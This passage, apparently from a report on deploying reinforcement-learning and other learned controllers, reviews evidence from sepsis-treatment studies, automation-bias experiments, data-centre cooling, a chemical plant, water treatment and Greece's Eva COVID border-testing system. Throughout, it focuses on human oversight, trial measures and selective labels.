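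A second study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, is meant to test whether doctors can feasibly use the software in real time at patients' bedsides, before a large randomised trial. The plan was to enrol 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients. An older copy of the registry record gives June 2023 as the planned end date, but enrolment had still not begun in February 2026. XP2's entry describes XP1 as finished, but XP1's own entry still listed it as enrolling in April 2026. Neither study appears to have published results. Eight years after the original claim, there is no public evidence that the AI Clinician helps or harms patients when doctors use it.

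### What happened with a sepsis alert in wide use

By contrast, the Epic Sepsis Model reached many hospitals before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. Unlike an RL policy, it only predicts a patient's risk of sepsis and does not recommend a treatment. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), it updates its estimate every 20 minutes and is part of medical record software that serves 54% of patients in the United States.

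*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that independent validation found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Of 100 patients with sepsis, the model would flag 33 and miss 67. It would also flag about 242 patients without sepsis, whom staff would have to check. The Michigan work also suggests that the model's score may partly reflect doctors' own suspicions. If ordering a blood test for infection raises the score, for example, the doctor may get an alert about something she already believes.

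A retrospective test at a second hospital could have revealed the low sensitivity, but only a study of the workflow can show whether staff start ignoring an alert that is wrong seven times out of eight.

TREWS, another sepsis alert that does not use RL, has better evidence from live use. Scientific American reports that about 2,000 health workers at five sites used it over two years, in more than 760,000 patient encounters. In an analysis of over 590,000 encounters, the share of patients who died in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. But the comparison was not randomised. Staff may have been slower with patients whose symptoms were confusing or who were already dying, and who would have done worse anyway.

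### Does human approval make a tool safe?

A common safeguard is to let the tool recommend and a human decide. It fails if people accept bad recommendations because the computer made them, a tendency called *automation bias*.

Festor and colleagues measured this in 2025 with 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctor chose doses, saw the AI's advice, and chose again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the AI's dose if the system were about to give it automatically. The researchers wrote the AI's advice themselves and made a third of it dangerous, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

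Doctors stopped 83% of the dangerous doses and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for dangerous doses, but this includes cases where the doctor only asked for a senior opinion, which may not be available at night.

Conditions also favoured the doctors, who had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on live patients. The dangerous doses were meant to be obvious, but *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that doctors in a pilot agreed with the safe and unsafe labels only 93% of the time, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been reasonable disagreements. In the eye-tracking data, doctors looked longer at dangerous advice but did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor to work out what was wrong with it.

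People do much worse when the errors are less obvious. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 50 family doctors in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

Many developers hope that explanations will help. Nagendran and colleagues tested this with 86 intensive-care doctors, who each prescribed for 16 patients on a computer. Seeing the AI Clinician's suggested dose shifted their fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres per hour, relative to doctors who saw no advice. When doctors also saw a list of the measurements that had influenced the AI, the shift was 85 millilitres per hour, which was not measurably different. How useful the doctors found the explanations did not predict whether they followed the advice, so a trial cannot rely on asking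 users whether they find a tool helpful. These explanations were very simple, so better ones might still work.

Sivaraman and colleagues varied the form of the advice. They gave each of 228 US critical-care physicians up to six written cases, all chosen to be difficult, and hid the advice for one of them. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

| Advice shown | Doctors chose a best-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
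|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice had a statistically significant effect compared with no advice. The only clear difference was between a single recommendation and a list of options to avoid. This is surprising, because a single recommendation seems the easiest to accept without thinking.

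The share of doctors who chose exactly the AI's plan rose from 8.0% without advice to 26.8% with it, and the rise was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. Other doctors used the recommendation as a starting point and moved one step away from it, for example to a slightly lower fluid dose. They did this more often when the advice was poor, and it usually improved the result. The AI may have made them think harder about the patient, but that explanation needs more support, because only seven of the 158 participants who left comments reported it.

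Some designers of power-grid tools also prefer to show operators several options, with evidence for and against each, to discourage blind acceptance. The sepsis results are a good reason to test this approach with operators first, though they don't show that it is wrong for grids.

Human approval stops some bad actions. The share it stops depends on how obvious the errors are, how much time people have and how the screen presents the advice. A safety case that relies on an operator to catch a particular kind of error needs a measurement of how often that operator catches it using the same screen.

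### Grid, rail and air-traffic operators

Little evidence of this kind exists for infrastructure so far. AI4REALNET, an EU research project, is developing AI assistants for people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes how control-room staff make decisions, based on work with the grid operators RTE and TenneT, the German and Swiss railways, and Portugal's air-traffic service.

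By September 2025, the project had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. It had also written protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust, and built software that disturbs the simulated networks with cyberattacks and equipment failures. Slides from AI4REALNET (2026) show several RL agents connected to a grid simulator, an operator's screen and an alarm function. But the project's report gives no results from tests with operators. Its publication list includes a user-experience evaluation of a grid-congestion tool, but the sepsis studies found that users' opinions of a tool may not match how they use it.

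Mussi and colleagues explain that grid engineers already check possible actions in a simulation before they carry them out. An engineer who doubts an AI's proposal can test it the same way, whereas a doctor can't try a dose on a simulated copy of the patient. The simulation only helps if the engineer has time to run it and it doesn't share the AI's errors.

Mussi and colleagues describe the time available with a *last time to decide*:

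$$t_{\text{last}} = t_{\text{deadline}} - t_{\text{lead}}$$

where $t_{\text{deadline}}$ is when the action must take effect and $t_{\text{lead}}$ is how long it takes to work. If an overloaded line will disconnect in 15 minutes and rerouting the power takes five, the operator has ten minutes to decide. A proposal that arrives after nine minutes leaves one minute for review, which is too little for a careful check in the simulator.

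### What a trial should measure

Overrides are easy to count, but the total can mislead. Suppose staff receive 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are dangerous, and respond like the doctors on the simulated ward. They stop 83 of the dangerous ones and 2,871 of the safe ones. About 97% of their overrides reject safe recommendations, and 17 dangerous actions still go ahead. A manager who saw only the total of 2,954 overrides might conclude that staff were watching the tool closely, or that the tool was very poor.

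The more important number is *wrong acceptances*, the share of bad recommendations that staff accept. Measuring it requires knowing which recommendations were bad. At the chlorine plant, an engineer could review a random sample of accepted doses the next day, when the readings from the far end of the network are in. The border agency could test some of the travellers the allocator did not select.

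*Time to decide* should cover the slow decisions as well as the average. Sivaraman and colleagues recorded a median of 106 seconds per case. An operator who took that long over each of 288 chlorine doses a day would spend eight and a half hours approving them. The operator would presumably start clicking through without reading. In a trial, decision times would then shrink from week to week while wrong acceptances rose.

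*Skill without the tool* matters because operators are part of the fallback. Mussi and colleagues say that systems which take over mental work must preserve human skills. A utility could have its operators control the dose by hand in a simulator before it introduces the controller, then repeat the exercise every six months. If they get slower or make more mistakes, the fallback has become weaker, even though every live reading looks fine.

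Outcomes come last, and they need a comparison. Fewer low-chlorine readings after the controller arrives may only mean a cool summer.

### Disasters too rare to appear in a trial

A trial is unlikely to include the events that people fear most. If a dangerous failure of the chlorine supply happens once in 50 years at a typical plant, ten plants would average 0.2 such failures a year, so a one-year trial at those plants would most likely include none. If the controller doubled the risk, the average would be 0.4, and the trial would still probably include none. A longer trial would expose more customers to a tool that might be dangerous. By this argument, trials can show whether a tool is useful but provide little evidence about disasters.

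Supporters of trials reply that people can test the tool without waiting for a real disaster. Airlines, power companies and hospitals already rehearse emergencies in simulators, and they can include the new tool in the same exercises. Doctors in the simulated ward faced 76 dangerous recommendations without risk to any patient. A good system might take years to produce that many in real use.

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) go further in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. They assess AI agents with the simulator-based curriculum that a regulator has certified for trainee controllers, which gives the agents a standard that their developers did not write. But the exam was designed for people, and a person who can handle a busy sector can usually also cope with a misspelled flight number. An AI agent that passes may lack some ability that the examiners never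 thought to test.

Drills, like any simulation, contain only emergencies that somebody thought of. The participants also know that something is about to go wrong. The doctors on the simulated ward saw dangerous advice in one case out of three, but an operator who has accepted good doses for six months may well react differently to the first bad one.

A utility could reduce this last problem by occasionally planting a faulty recommendation in an ordinary shift, without warning. For example, the chlorine software might suggest 0.4 mg/L during a quiet night shift. A block outside the software would keep the planted dose from reaching the pump, and the supervisor would tell the operator about the test straight afterwards. Staff would have to agree to the scheme in advance, and the utility would need to test the block before every exercise.

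## What installed systems in infrastructure have shown

A few companies and towns have let learned controllers run real equipment for months or longer. Most followed the first view and kept the plant's own limits and controls in place around the policy. The best-documented controllers also went through field trials, as the third view recommends. None of the published accounts contains a full safety argument for the policy itself, and nearly all the results measure energy and chemicals saved rather than harm avoided.

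### Cooling in data centres and other buildings

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built software that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. It cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so Google gave a later version direct control at several sites.

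*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes software that Google used to control data centre cooling. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how much energy different settings would use. The software discarded settings that broke the operators' limits or whose predicted effects were too uncertain, then sent the best of the rest to the site, where the local control system checked them against its own limits. Staff could return to the conventional rules at any time. Google also kept the software within a narrower range of settings than it might have used, and so gave up some savings.

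Efficiency, measured as energy per unit of cooling to account for changes in demand, was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. But no conventional controller ran over the same months for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from weather or other changes at the sites.

It is also unclear whether this system used RL. Gamble and Gao never use the term. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed RL, because it may have been model predictive control. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) use both labels for a separate data-centre project, calling their method RL in the abstract of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*. For assurance, the label matters less than whether the software checks each action against explicit limits, which Google's did.

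*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) uses an algorithm similar to Google's and does call it RL. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane, tested it on two chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. One served a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

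In each three-month test, the policy and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. The team dropped the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The policy used 9% less energy at the campus and 13% less at the other building. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so the savings might have been larger at an average plant. But they were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment ran near its maximum and left the policy few options.

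The policy had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. It could always meet the action limits, but whether it met the sensor limits depended on the accuracy of a learned prediction. The building's control system could change an unsafe action. If the policy exceeded a limit by too much, or could find no permitted action, the plant went back to Trane's rules until a person switched the policy on again.

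The limits were hard to write because the building managers had never had to state them so exactly, and some combinations ruled out every possible action. Trane's own controller sometimes took actions that the policy's limits forbade, so the team relaxed those limits. That is reasonable when the limits protect shoppers' comfort, but a water utility could not relax its minimum chlorine level to suit a controller.

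The team also retrained the policy every day and let it try uncertain but promising actions 5% of the time. Because the policy was in charge on alternate days, a three-month test covers about 45 versions, each in control for one day. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the whole routine of retraining and checking than for any one version.

Early on, the learned model's predictions barely depended on the settings it was supposed to choose. Trane's rules had nearly always produced the same settings, so the model could predict energy use from the weather and demand alone. It scored well on accuracy but could not predict the effect of changing a setting. The team found this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. These checks became the main test of whether to install a new version, and they are the closest thing in this case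 to evidence for the policy itself.

In another episode, a sensible action depended on a hidden fault. The water temperature had a limit of 45°F, but a chiller's own sensor read 2°F too high, so the policy learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F. If a technician then recalibrated the sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47°F until the policy adapted. This hardly matters in a shopping centre, but a chlorine controller that had learned to correct for a faulty probe could give the wrong dose after somebody fixed the probe.

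### A distillation column in Japan

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. At a plant owned by the Japanese chemical company JSR, operators set some of the column's valves by hand because conventional controllers could not handle sudden temperature changes from rain and snow. Yokogawa (2022), a maker of industrial control systems, reported that an RL policy had set the valves by itself for 35 days in January and February 2022. The policy had to keep the liquid at the right level and use as much waste heat as possible.

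The two companies spent 18 months on the project. The team trained the policy in a simulator built from the plant's design data, then ran it on old records, including records of past problems, and on live readings. Experienced operators judged the instructions it produced from the live readings before it controlled anything. When the policy took control, the plant kept its existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and the companies had a plan for a malfunction.

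In March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the policy. By then the policy had run for almost a year, apart from a maintenance shutdown, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. The same policy stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. The companies reported no problems and said that the plant used 40% less steam under the policy than under manual control.

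The owner kept this policy after a long trial, so this case is better evidence of practical use than the cooling experiments. But the comparison is weaker, because the 40% is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, and there were no alternating periods of manual and automatic control. The announcements also don't include how often the interlocks acted or an operator took over, although according to the 2022 announcement, the policy needed "basically, no human intervention".

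If the policy fails, the obvious fallback is an operator working the valves by hand, since conventional controllers could not do the job. But both companies present the end of manual control as a benefit, partly because experienced staff are retiring. This could weaken the fallback, because after a few winters there may be nobody on shift who has controlled the column by hand in a snowstorm.

### Water treatment in Alberta

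Work at Drayton Valley, a town in the Canadian province of Alberta, is closer to the chlorine example. A small experimental plant was running inside the town's waterworks by October 2020, according to the University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener, more efficient* (2020). For its first few years, the pilot's treated water went into the sewer, as Amii's *ISL Adapt* explains, so a mistake could not reach the town's taps. (Amii is a machine-learning institute in Alberta.)

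Academic work at the plant has focused on predicting sensor readings. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) tested RL prediction methods there. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to choose training settings, such as how fast a predictor learns, without trying them on the live plant. No simulator of the plant exists, so they built a substitute from old records. To simulate what happens next, it finds the past moments most similar to the current one and uses what followed them.

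The stand-in produced 30,000 steps of realistic membrane pressure, and it generally ranked the training settings in the right order. Two neural networks that predicted one step at a time tended to break down after 50 to 100 steps. But the software in this study takes no actions, so the stand-in does not have to predict how the plant would respond to a different chemical dose, as it would for a control policy.

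RL Core, a company founded in 2024, sells controllers that do take actions. Its chief technology officer, Martha White, is one of Coblin's co-authors. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* describes software that sets the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump so filters can remove them. The software acts by itself within limits that operators set. The company reports 13% lower chemical costs and says the plant now responds to changes in one hour instead of 12. It calls this a 95% improvement, but the reduction in response time is 92%.

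*AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations*, published by the local government association Alberta Municipalities, also reports a 13% reduction in chemical use and 15% less water wasted in cleaning the filters. It does not state who measured either figure, so it may be repeating the company's numbers.

Other figures are harder to reconcile. On the front page of its website, RL Core claims a 47% cut in chemicals for odour-removing scrubbers at the utility EPCOR. RL Core's *How Smart Process Automation Cut Wastewater Chemical Costs By $75,000 Annually* reports a saving of roughly 25% for scrubbers at an unnamed wastewater plant. The two figures could come from different plants or periods. The front page also lists a 14.6% reduction in filter-cleaning water at EPCOR, which closely resembles the 15% that Alberta Municipalities reports for Drayton Valley.

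RL Core's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent* reports that a filter under the company's control went from less permeable than a comparison filter to more permeable, a 25% increase in ten months. But according to a caption, another AI agent ran the comparison filter until September. For much of the year, the test therefore compared two AI controllers, so it cannot show how much either improved on conventional control.

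By June 2026, RLCore was selling a version that keeps learning on the live plant and that operators can override. In its press release, the company claims savings of 15 to 25% in chemicals and energy, more than the 13% at Drayton Valley. Managers from the town and EPCOR praise the results in the same release. Amii's *From Research to Reality* says the technology is in use at three plants in Alberta and British Columbia and reports a gain of 10 to 20%.

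None of these accounts gives figures for water quality before and after. Coagulation also comes early in treatment, so filtration and disinfection can still catch some mistakes. Chlorine is often the last barrier before the tap, so success with coagulant dosing does not show that a policy should control chlorine dosing.

Some wastewater plants have used learned models, though not necessarily RL, for chlorine-based disinfection. *Development and Deployment of Data Driven Optimization Models in Full Scale Wastewater* describes a model that advised operators on aeration at a plant in Tucson, Arizona. It also describes 14 later models at eight plants, including some for dosing hypochlorite. The Tucson operators followed the advice 65% of the time, with estimated power savings of 15 to 20%. The Tucson model ran from April 2022 to July 2024, then went offline because of plant maintenance.

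### Power grids and air traffic

Evidence from live power grids is much weaker. Lists of RL installations often include voltage control in China's Jiangsu province. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an early paper on the same kind of task, describes software that adjusted five generators on a simulated grid with 14 connection points and learned to correct voltages outside the normal range. Supporting a claim about a live installation would require the software's level of authority, its time in service and a comparison with the previous controls, none of which a simulation provides.

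Assistants for grid control rooms, such as those from the AI4REALNET project, are also still short of published results with operators.

A British air-traffic example is less advanced than it looks. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an RL agent from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs Britain's en-route air traffic control. The agent recommends turns and altitude changes in one sector of London's airspace. A human controller decides whether to pass them on to pilots, a safety officer watches, and the agent's policy stays fixed throughout.

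This trial has not happened. It comes from a teaching case with discussion questions, which calls it a "plausible near-future scenario". The agent and the systems around it are still being researched in simulation. The case is inconsistent about how far that research has got. It first states that the agent has passed the simulator course adapted from controllers' training, but then says that other kinds of software have taken the course and asks whether the RL agent should.

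The example is still useful for planning because it raises the questions of what should happen if radar data become stale while the agent keeps giving confident advice, and who may stop the trial. But it is not evidence that RL works with live air traffic.

### What the installations have in common

The systems that directly control equipment all work on processes that change over minutes or hours. They choose from a limited set of actions, the plant's older protections stay in place, and staff can switch the policy off. These features would make any new controller easier to try, and a utility looking for a first use of RL would do well to start with a job that has all of them.

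Each has limits, though. A slow process gives staff time to notice a mistake, but the mistake can also take longer to show. Luo and colleagues left the number of running chillers to hand-written rules because a chiller had to stay on or off for two hours and their model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Controlling chlorine that takes 12 hours to reach the last customer would be harder than the chiller decision they withheld from the policy.

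Limiting a policy's actions helps only if the limits are right, and the cooling team wrote limits that contradicted each other even with expert help. Switching off a policy does not reverse what it has already done. This matters less in a chiller plant, which can cool its water again, than in a water utility, which can't recall badly treated water that people have drunk. Neither interlocks nor shields can stop a danger that the plant does not measure.

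It is hard to say how much the protections contributed to the good results. Luo and colleagues mention times when the building's controls took over from the policy, but they don't say how many. If that happened twice in three months, the policy probably behaved well, but if it happened every afternoon, much of the good performance came from the older controller. Only a log of interventions would show how much of the success at these installations was due to the policies.

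### Successes are easier to find than failures

Almost all the results come from the companies that built or bought these systems. These companies have good access to the data, but they also have a reason to publish good news. A supplier can leave a failed pilot off its website, and a utility may not report one because it would rather not explain to its customers why it tried the system.

Selective publication can make a controller that saves nothing on average look effective. Suppose 20 plants try such a controller, and chance changes each plant's chemical bill with a standard deviation of 10%. About three plants will see savings of more than 10%. If only those three publish, the average published saving will be about 15%, close to several of the figures above. This example does not show that the reported savings are due to luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for Luo and colleagues'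 results, which came from alternating days, than for a simple before-and-after comparison.

None of the accounts here describes an owner removing a system because it performed badly. Tucson's model went offline, but for maintenance. The absence of reported failures is weak evidence of safety when there is no obvious place to report them. Luo and colleagues' list of stuck sensors, wrong units and contradictory limits is more useful to another engineer than many success stories.

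Savings can even reduce safety, as when a chlorine policy settles at its lowest permitted dose. A utility that wants safety evidence should ask for counts of limit violations, near misses and interventions, the hours spent on the fallback, and the same figures for the old controller. The cooling study comes closest to providing this evidence. It reports that the policy stayed within its sensor limits about as often as Trane's rules did.

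The table gives the latest status each account supports. An announcement from 2018 or 2023 does not show that a system is still running in 2026.

| Installation and task | Authority | Protections and fallback | Duration and latest status | Comparator | Reported result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, cooling (possibly not RL) | Direct action | Two sets of limits; conventional rules | Nine months of results; in use in August 2018 | Past performance | Efficiency 12% better at first, later about 30% | Google and DeepMind |
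| Campus and mixed-use building, cooling | Direct action | Limits, operator switch; Trane's rules | Three months each; field experiments only | Trane's rules on alternate days | 9% and 13% less energy | DeepMind, Google and Trane |
| JSR, later ENEOS Materials, distillation column | Direct action | Existing interlocks and a malfunction plan; probably manual control | 35 days, then almost a year; adopted in March 2023 | Earlier manual control | 40% less steam | Yokogawa and the plant's owner |
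| Drayton Valley, coagulant dose | Direct action within operators' limits | Operator override; probably manual dosing | Results from 2025; customer still positive in June 2026 | Operators' dosing | 13% lower chemical costs | RL Core |
| EPCOR, scrubber chemicals | Direct action within operators' limits | Operator override | Less than 12 months; customer still positive in June 2026 | Unclear | 47% less chemical | RL Core |
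| Tucson, aeration (possibly not RL) | Advice only | Operators decide | April 2022 to July 2024, then offline for maintenance | Unclear | Estimated 15 to 20% less power | Probably the developers |
| London airspace, turns and altitudes | Advice only, in a hypothetical trial | Human controller decides | Simulation only | None | No live result | Nobody yet |

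## Triage in biosecurity

A biosecurity agency has more cases than it can check, so any way of choosing among them lets some threats through. If it rejects a learned policy, it has no fallback as safe as the one available to the operators of a cooling plant, who can return to the old rules and keep the building cool.

Border officials don't have enough tests for every traveller, and port inspectors can open only some of the containers that might carry insects or plant diseases. Companies that make DNA to order need people to review the orders their software flags. Public-health staff may get more reports of possible outbreaks than they can follow up.

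Biosecurity triage doesn't necessarily involve RL. Software that screens DNA orders mainly looks for similarity to known hazardous sequences, while port inspectors and outbreak teams can work from fixed sampling rates or statistical risk scores. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a review, mentions a few applications of RL to epidemics, mostly for logistics and allocating resources.

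Some RL tools for testing are only proposals. Wang, Yahav and Padmanabhan (2020), in *Whom to Test?*, designed an algorithm that picks people to test for COVID-19 by combining contact tracing, location and random sampling. In a simulation of New York City, it found infected people quickly, and the results suggested it would lead to fewer deaths than testing only people with symptoms. *A framework for optimizing COVID-19 testing policy* (2020) proposes a similar method that keeps experts involved as the policy changes.

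### How Eva chose whom to test

In the summer of 2020, Greece used an RL system called Eva to decide which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. *Interpretable O.R. for High stakes Decisions*, from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, calls Eva the first national-scale RL system deployed against the pandemic.

*Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* describes how Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues built Eva with the Greek government. Eva ran from 6 August to 30 October. In August and September it processed about 41,830 households a day and allocated about 5,400 tests, enough for 16.7% of arrivals at 40 ports of entry. The operation also needed 120 teams of nurses and doctors and 32 laboratories.

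Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, with details such as age group, gender, and country and region of origin. Eva sorted passengers into *types* that were likely to have similar infection rates. Using every combination of age, gender and region would have produced more than 500,000 types, most with very little data, so the team began with one type per country. They gave a region its own type only when its test results clearly differed from those expected at the country's overall rate. This produced a handful of regional types over the summer and none based on age or gender.

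Only about 0.2% of passengers were infected, so the share of positive tests was a poor guide for countries with few travellers. In one two-week sample, using that share for every country was less accurate than assuming that nobody was infected. Eva instead pulled each estimate towards the average:

$$\hat{r}_k = \frac{S_0}{S_0+n_k}\,\bar{r} \;+\; \frac{n_k}{S_0+n_k}\cdot\frac{x_k}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of passengers of type $k$ tested in the past two weeks, $x_k$ is the number who tested positive, and $\bar{r}$ is the average rate across types. $S_0$, which the team calculated from the data, determines how strongly each estimate is pulled toward that average. Suppose $S_0$ is 300 and the average is 0.2%. One positive among 100 tests then gives an estimate of 0.4% instead of 1%, while 30 positives among 3,000 tests give 0.93%.

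The team also tried gradient boosting, a standard machine-learning method, on 67,154 test results. Adding a single positive case from one country lowered the estimate for a second country by 81% and raised the estimate for a third by 504%. Officials would have struggled to explain such jumps, and they were using the estimates to decide on travel rules as well as tests.

Eva allocated the tests with a *bandit algorithm*, a simple form of RL named after slot machines. A gambler with several machines has to choose between playing the one that has paid best so far and trying others to learn how well they pay. Similarly, Eva had to balance testing the types with the highest estimated infection rates against testing types whose rates were uncertain. It gave each type an index that combined its estimated rate with the value of learning more about it, then allocated tests one at a time to the type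 with the highest index.

Laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return results, which complicates this. If the algorithm ignores tests already under way, an uncertain type stays uncertain until the results arrive, and the algorithm may spend thousands of tests on it. Eva therefore updated its uncertainty as soon as it allocated a test. If a type's rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the current estimate is $\hat{r} = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, the update is

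$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \hat{r}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + (1-\hat{r})$$

This leaves the estimated rate unchanged but reduces its variance, so the next test is more likely to go to another type. Bastani and colleagues compared allocations with and without this step for 1 September. Without it, the algorithm would have tested over half the passengers of a type with 0.54 infections per 1,000 and about 30% of those of a type with 2.89 per 1,000. With it, the algorithm would have tested nearly everyone of the riskier type and very few of the other.

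Eva used no neural network and was designed to keep learning rather than run a frozen policy. Officials could follow its estimates and allocations on a dashboard. Some of the team's collaborators at first thought it wasteful to test types with moderate estimated rates. Charts of the uncertainty in these estimates helped persuade them that such types might be riskier than they looked.

### How much Eva helped

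The team estimated that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected passengers without symptoms as random testing would have found in August and September, and 1.36 times as many later. The full analysis is in a companion paper published in *Nature* in 2021. The team also compared Eva with policies that set each country's chance of testing by its published cases, deaths or share of positive tests. Eva found an estimated 1.25 to 1.45 times as many of these passengers as those policies would have found in the peak season, and 1.09 to 1.14 times as many afterwards.

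Even with these gains, more than two-thirds of infected passengers would have entered without a positive test. Testing 16.7% of arrivals at random with perfect tests would find 16.7% of the infected ones, and 1.85 times that is about 31%.

Greece did not run random testing alongside Eva, so the team had to estimate how many infections random testing would have found. To illustrate one way to do this with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 travellers arrive from country A and 9,000 from country B. The agency tests 600 from A and finds six infections, then tests 400 from B and finds one. The estimated infection rates are 1% and 0.25%. A thousand random tests would include about 100 travellers from A and 900 from B, and would find about $1 + 2.25 = 3.25$ infections. The agency found seven, an estimated 2.2 times as many.

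One more positive from country B would have lowered that figure to 1.5, and finding no positives there would have raised it to 6. Eva's team had months of results, so its estimate should be much steadier, but this kind of calculation still depends on enough tests in low-risk groups. It also assumes that the people tested within a type resemble those the agency didn't test.

Eva's measured benefit also calls for caution because the people who built Eva measured it, and their published chart omits the actual number of infections found, for privacy reasons. Bastani and colleagues attribute the gain over the policies based on published figures "solely" to Eva's learning from recent tests. But those policies spread tests roughly in proportion to risk, while Eva tested nearly everyone from the riskiest types. A policy that used the same public figures but concentrated its tests similarly might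 have closed part of the gap.

Eva's results probably contained information that public statistics lacked. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Eva let Greece spot a surge in a country's infections a median of nine days earlier than algorithms using only public data would have.

How much finding infected passengers reduces illness in Greece depends on whether they isolate and how much the virus is already spreading inside the country. Nobody knows how the autumn would have gone without Eva, so Greece's return to lockdown when Eva stopped at the end of October does not show that it failed.

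### What one day's count can show

Suppose the hypothetical allocator has 1,000 perfectly accurate tests a day for 10,000 arrivals, of whom 20 are infected, the same 0.2% rate as in Greece. Random testing would find two of the infected arrivals on average. An allocator three times as effective would find six and miss 14.

Actual counts vary a lot around those averages. If each infected traveller has a 10% chance of a random test, the number found is approximately binomial:

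$$P(X = x) = \binom{20}{x}(0.1)^x(0.9)^{20-x}$$

Random testing therefore finds no infected travellers on about one day in eight, and four or more about as often. If the allocator gives each infected traveller a 30% chance of being tested, it finds between three and nine on about 92% of days and two or fewer on 3.5%.

A manager who compares one day of random testing with one day of targeted testing could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Even if targeted testing finds three times as many infections on average, random testing finds at least as many in about 7% of such comparisons. With the 1.85-fold gain reported for Eva, it does so in 29%. A 30-day comparison is much clearer, because random testing finds about 60 infections and targeted testing with a threefold gain finds about 180, with standard deviations of roughly 7 and 11.

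In practice, the number of infected arrivals changes from week to week. If the allocator finds six infected people in June and 12 in July, the agency cannot tell from the targeted tests alone whether the allocator improved or twice as many infected people arrived.

### Selective labels and the tests that must stay random

The agency learns outcomes only for the people it tests. This problem, called selective labels, can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose 1% of travellers from each of two countries are infected, and the agency tests 100 people from each. By chance it finds two infections among travellers from country A and none among those from country B. A policy that always tests the group with the higher recorded rate will then test only travellers from A, so the recorded rate for B will stay at zero.

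Bastani and colleagues warned that Eva would be "blind" to a surge in a moderate-risk type if it tested only the riskiest passengers. Eva used only the past two weeks of results, so its formula would assign the average rate to any type with no tests in that period ($n_k = 0$), even one with a severe outbreak. Eva avoided this by allocating a small number of tests to every type.

Other kinds of triage have the same gap. Inspectors don't learn what was in a container they never opened, and a pest that got through may not turn up in a forest until years later. An outbreak team that ignores an alert may never find out whether it was real. If developers train a policy on such records and treat unexamined cases as safe, it will learn to repeat the inspectors' past choices.

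Random tests are the simplest way to fill the gap. *A framework for optimizing COVID-19 testing policy* describes an earlier proposal to reserve a few tests for random screening so that officials can monitor the policy. Iceland tested both high-risk people and a randomly selected comparison group.

Suppose the allocator chooses 900 travellers to test and a random draw chooses the other 100. The random tests find an average of 0.2 infections a day. If the agency had targeted those 100 tests too, they would have found at most 0.6 a day. By testing at random, the agency therefore misses at most 0.4 more infections a day, or one every two and a half days.

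In return, it gets an estimate of the infection rate that does not depend on the allocator's choices, though this estimate improves slowly. Over a 90-day season, 9,000 random tests would find about 18 infections, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.12% to 0.32%. That range is narrow enough to tell whether the allocator was much better than random testing, but not whether its gain was 2.5 or 3.5.

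A small random sample is also slow to detect a new outbreak. If 200 travellers a day arrive from a country the allocator normally ignores, and six of them start arriving infected each day, 100 random daily tests spread over all arrivals would take about 17 days on average to find the first case. Ten tests a day reserved for that country would find one in about four days, plus the laboratory delay. But reserving ten tests for each of the roughly 170 countries that Eva dealt with in a typical fortnight would require 1,700 tests a day, more than the allocator has. The allocator needs some fully random tests to measure the overall rate and some exploration tests where the estimates are most uncertain.

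### No safe state to return to

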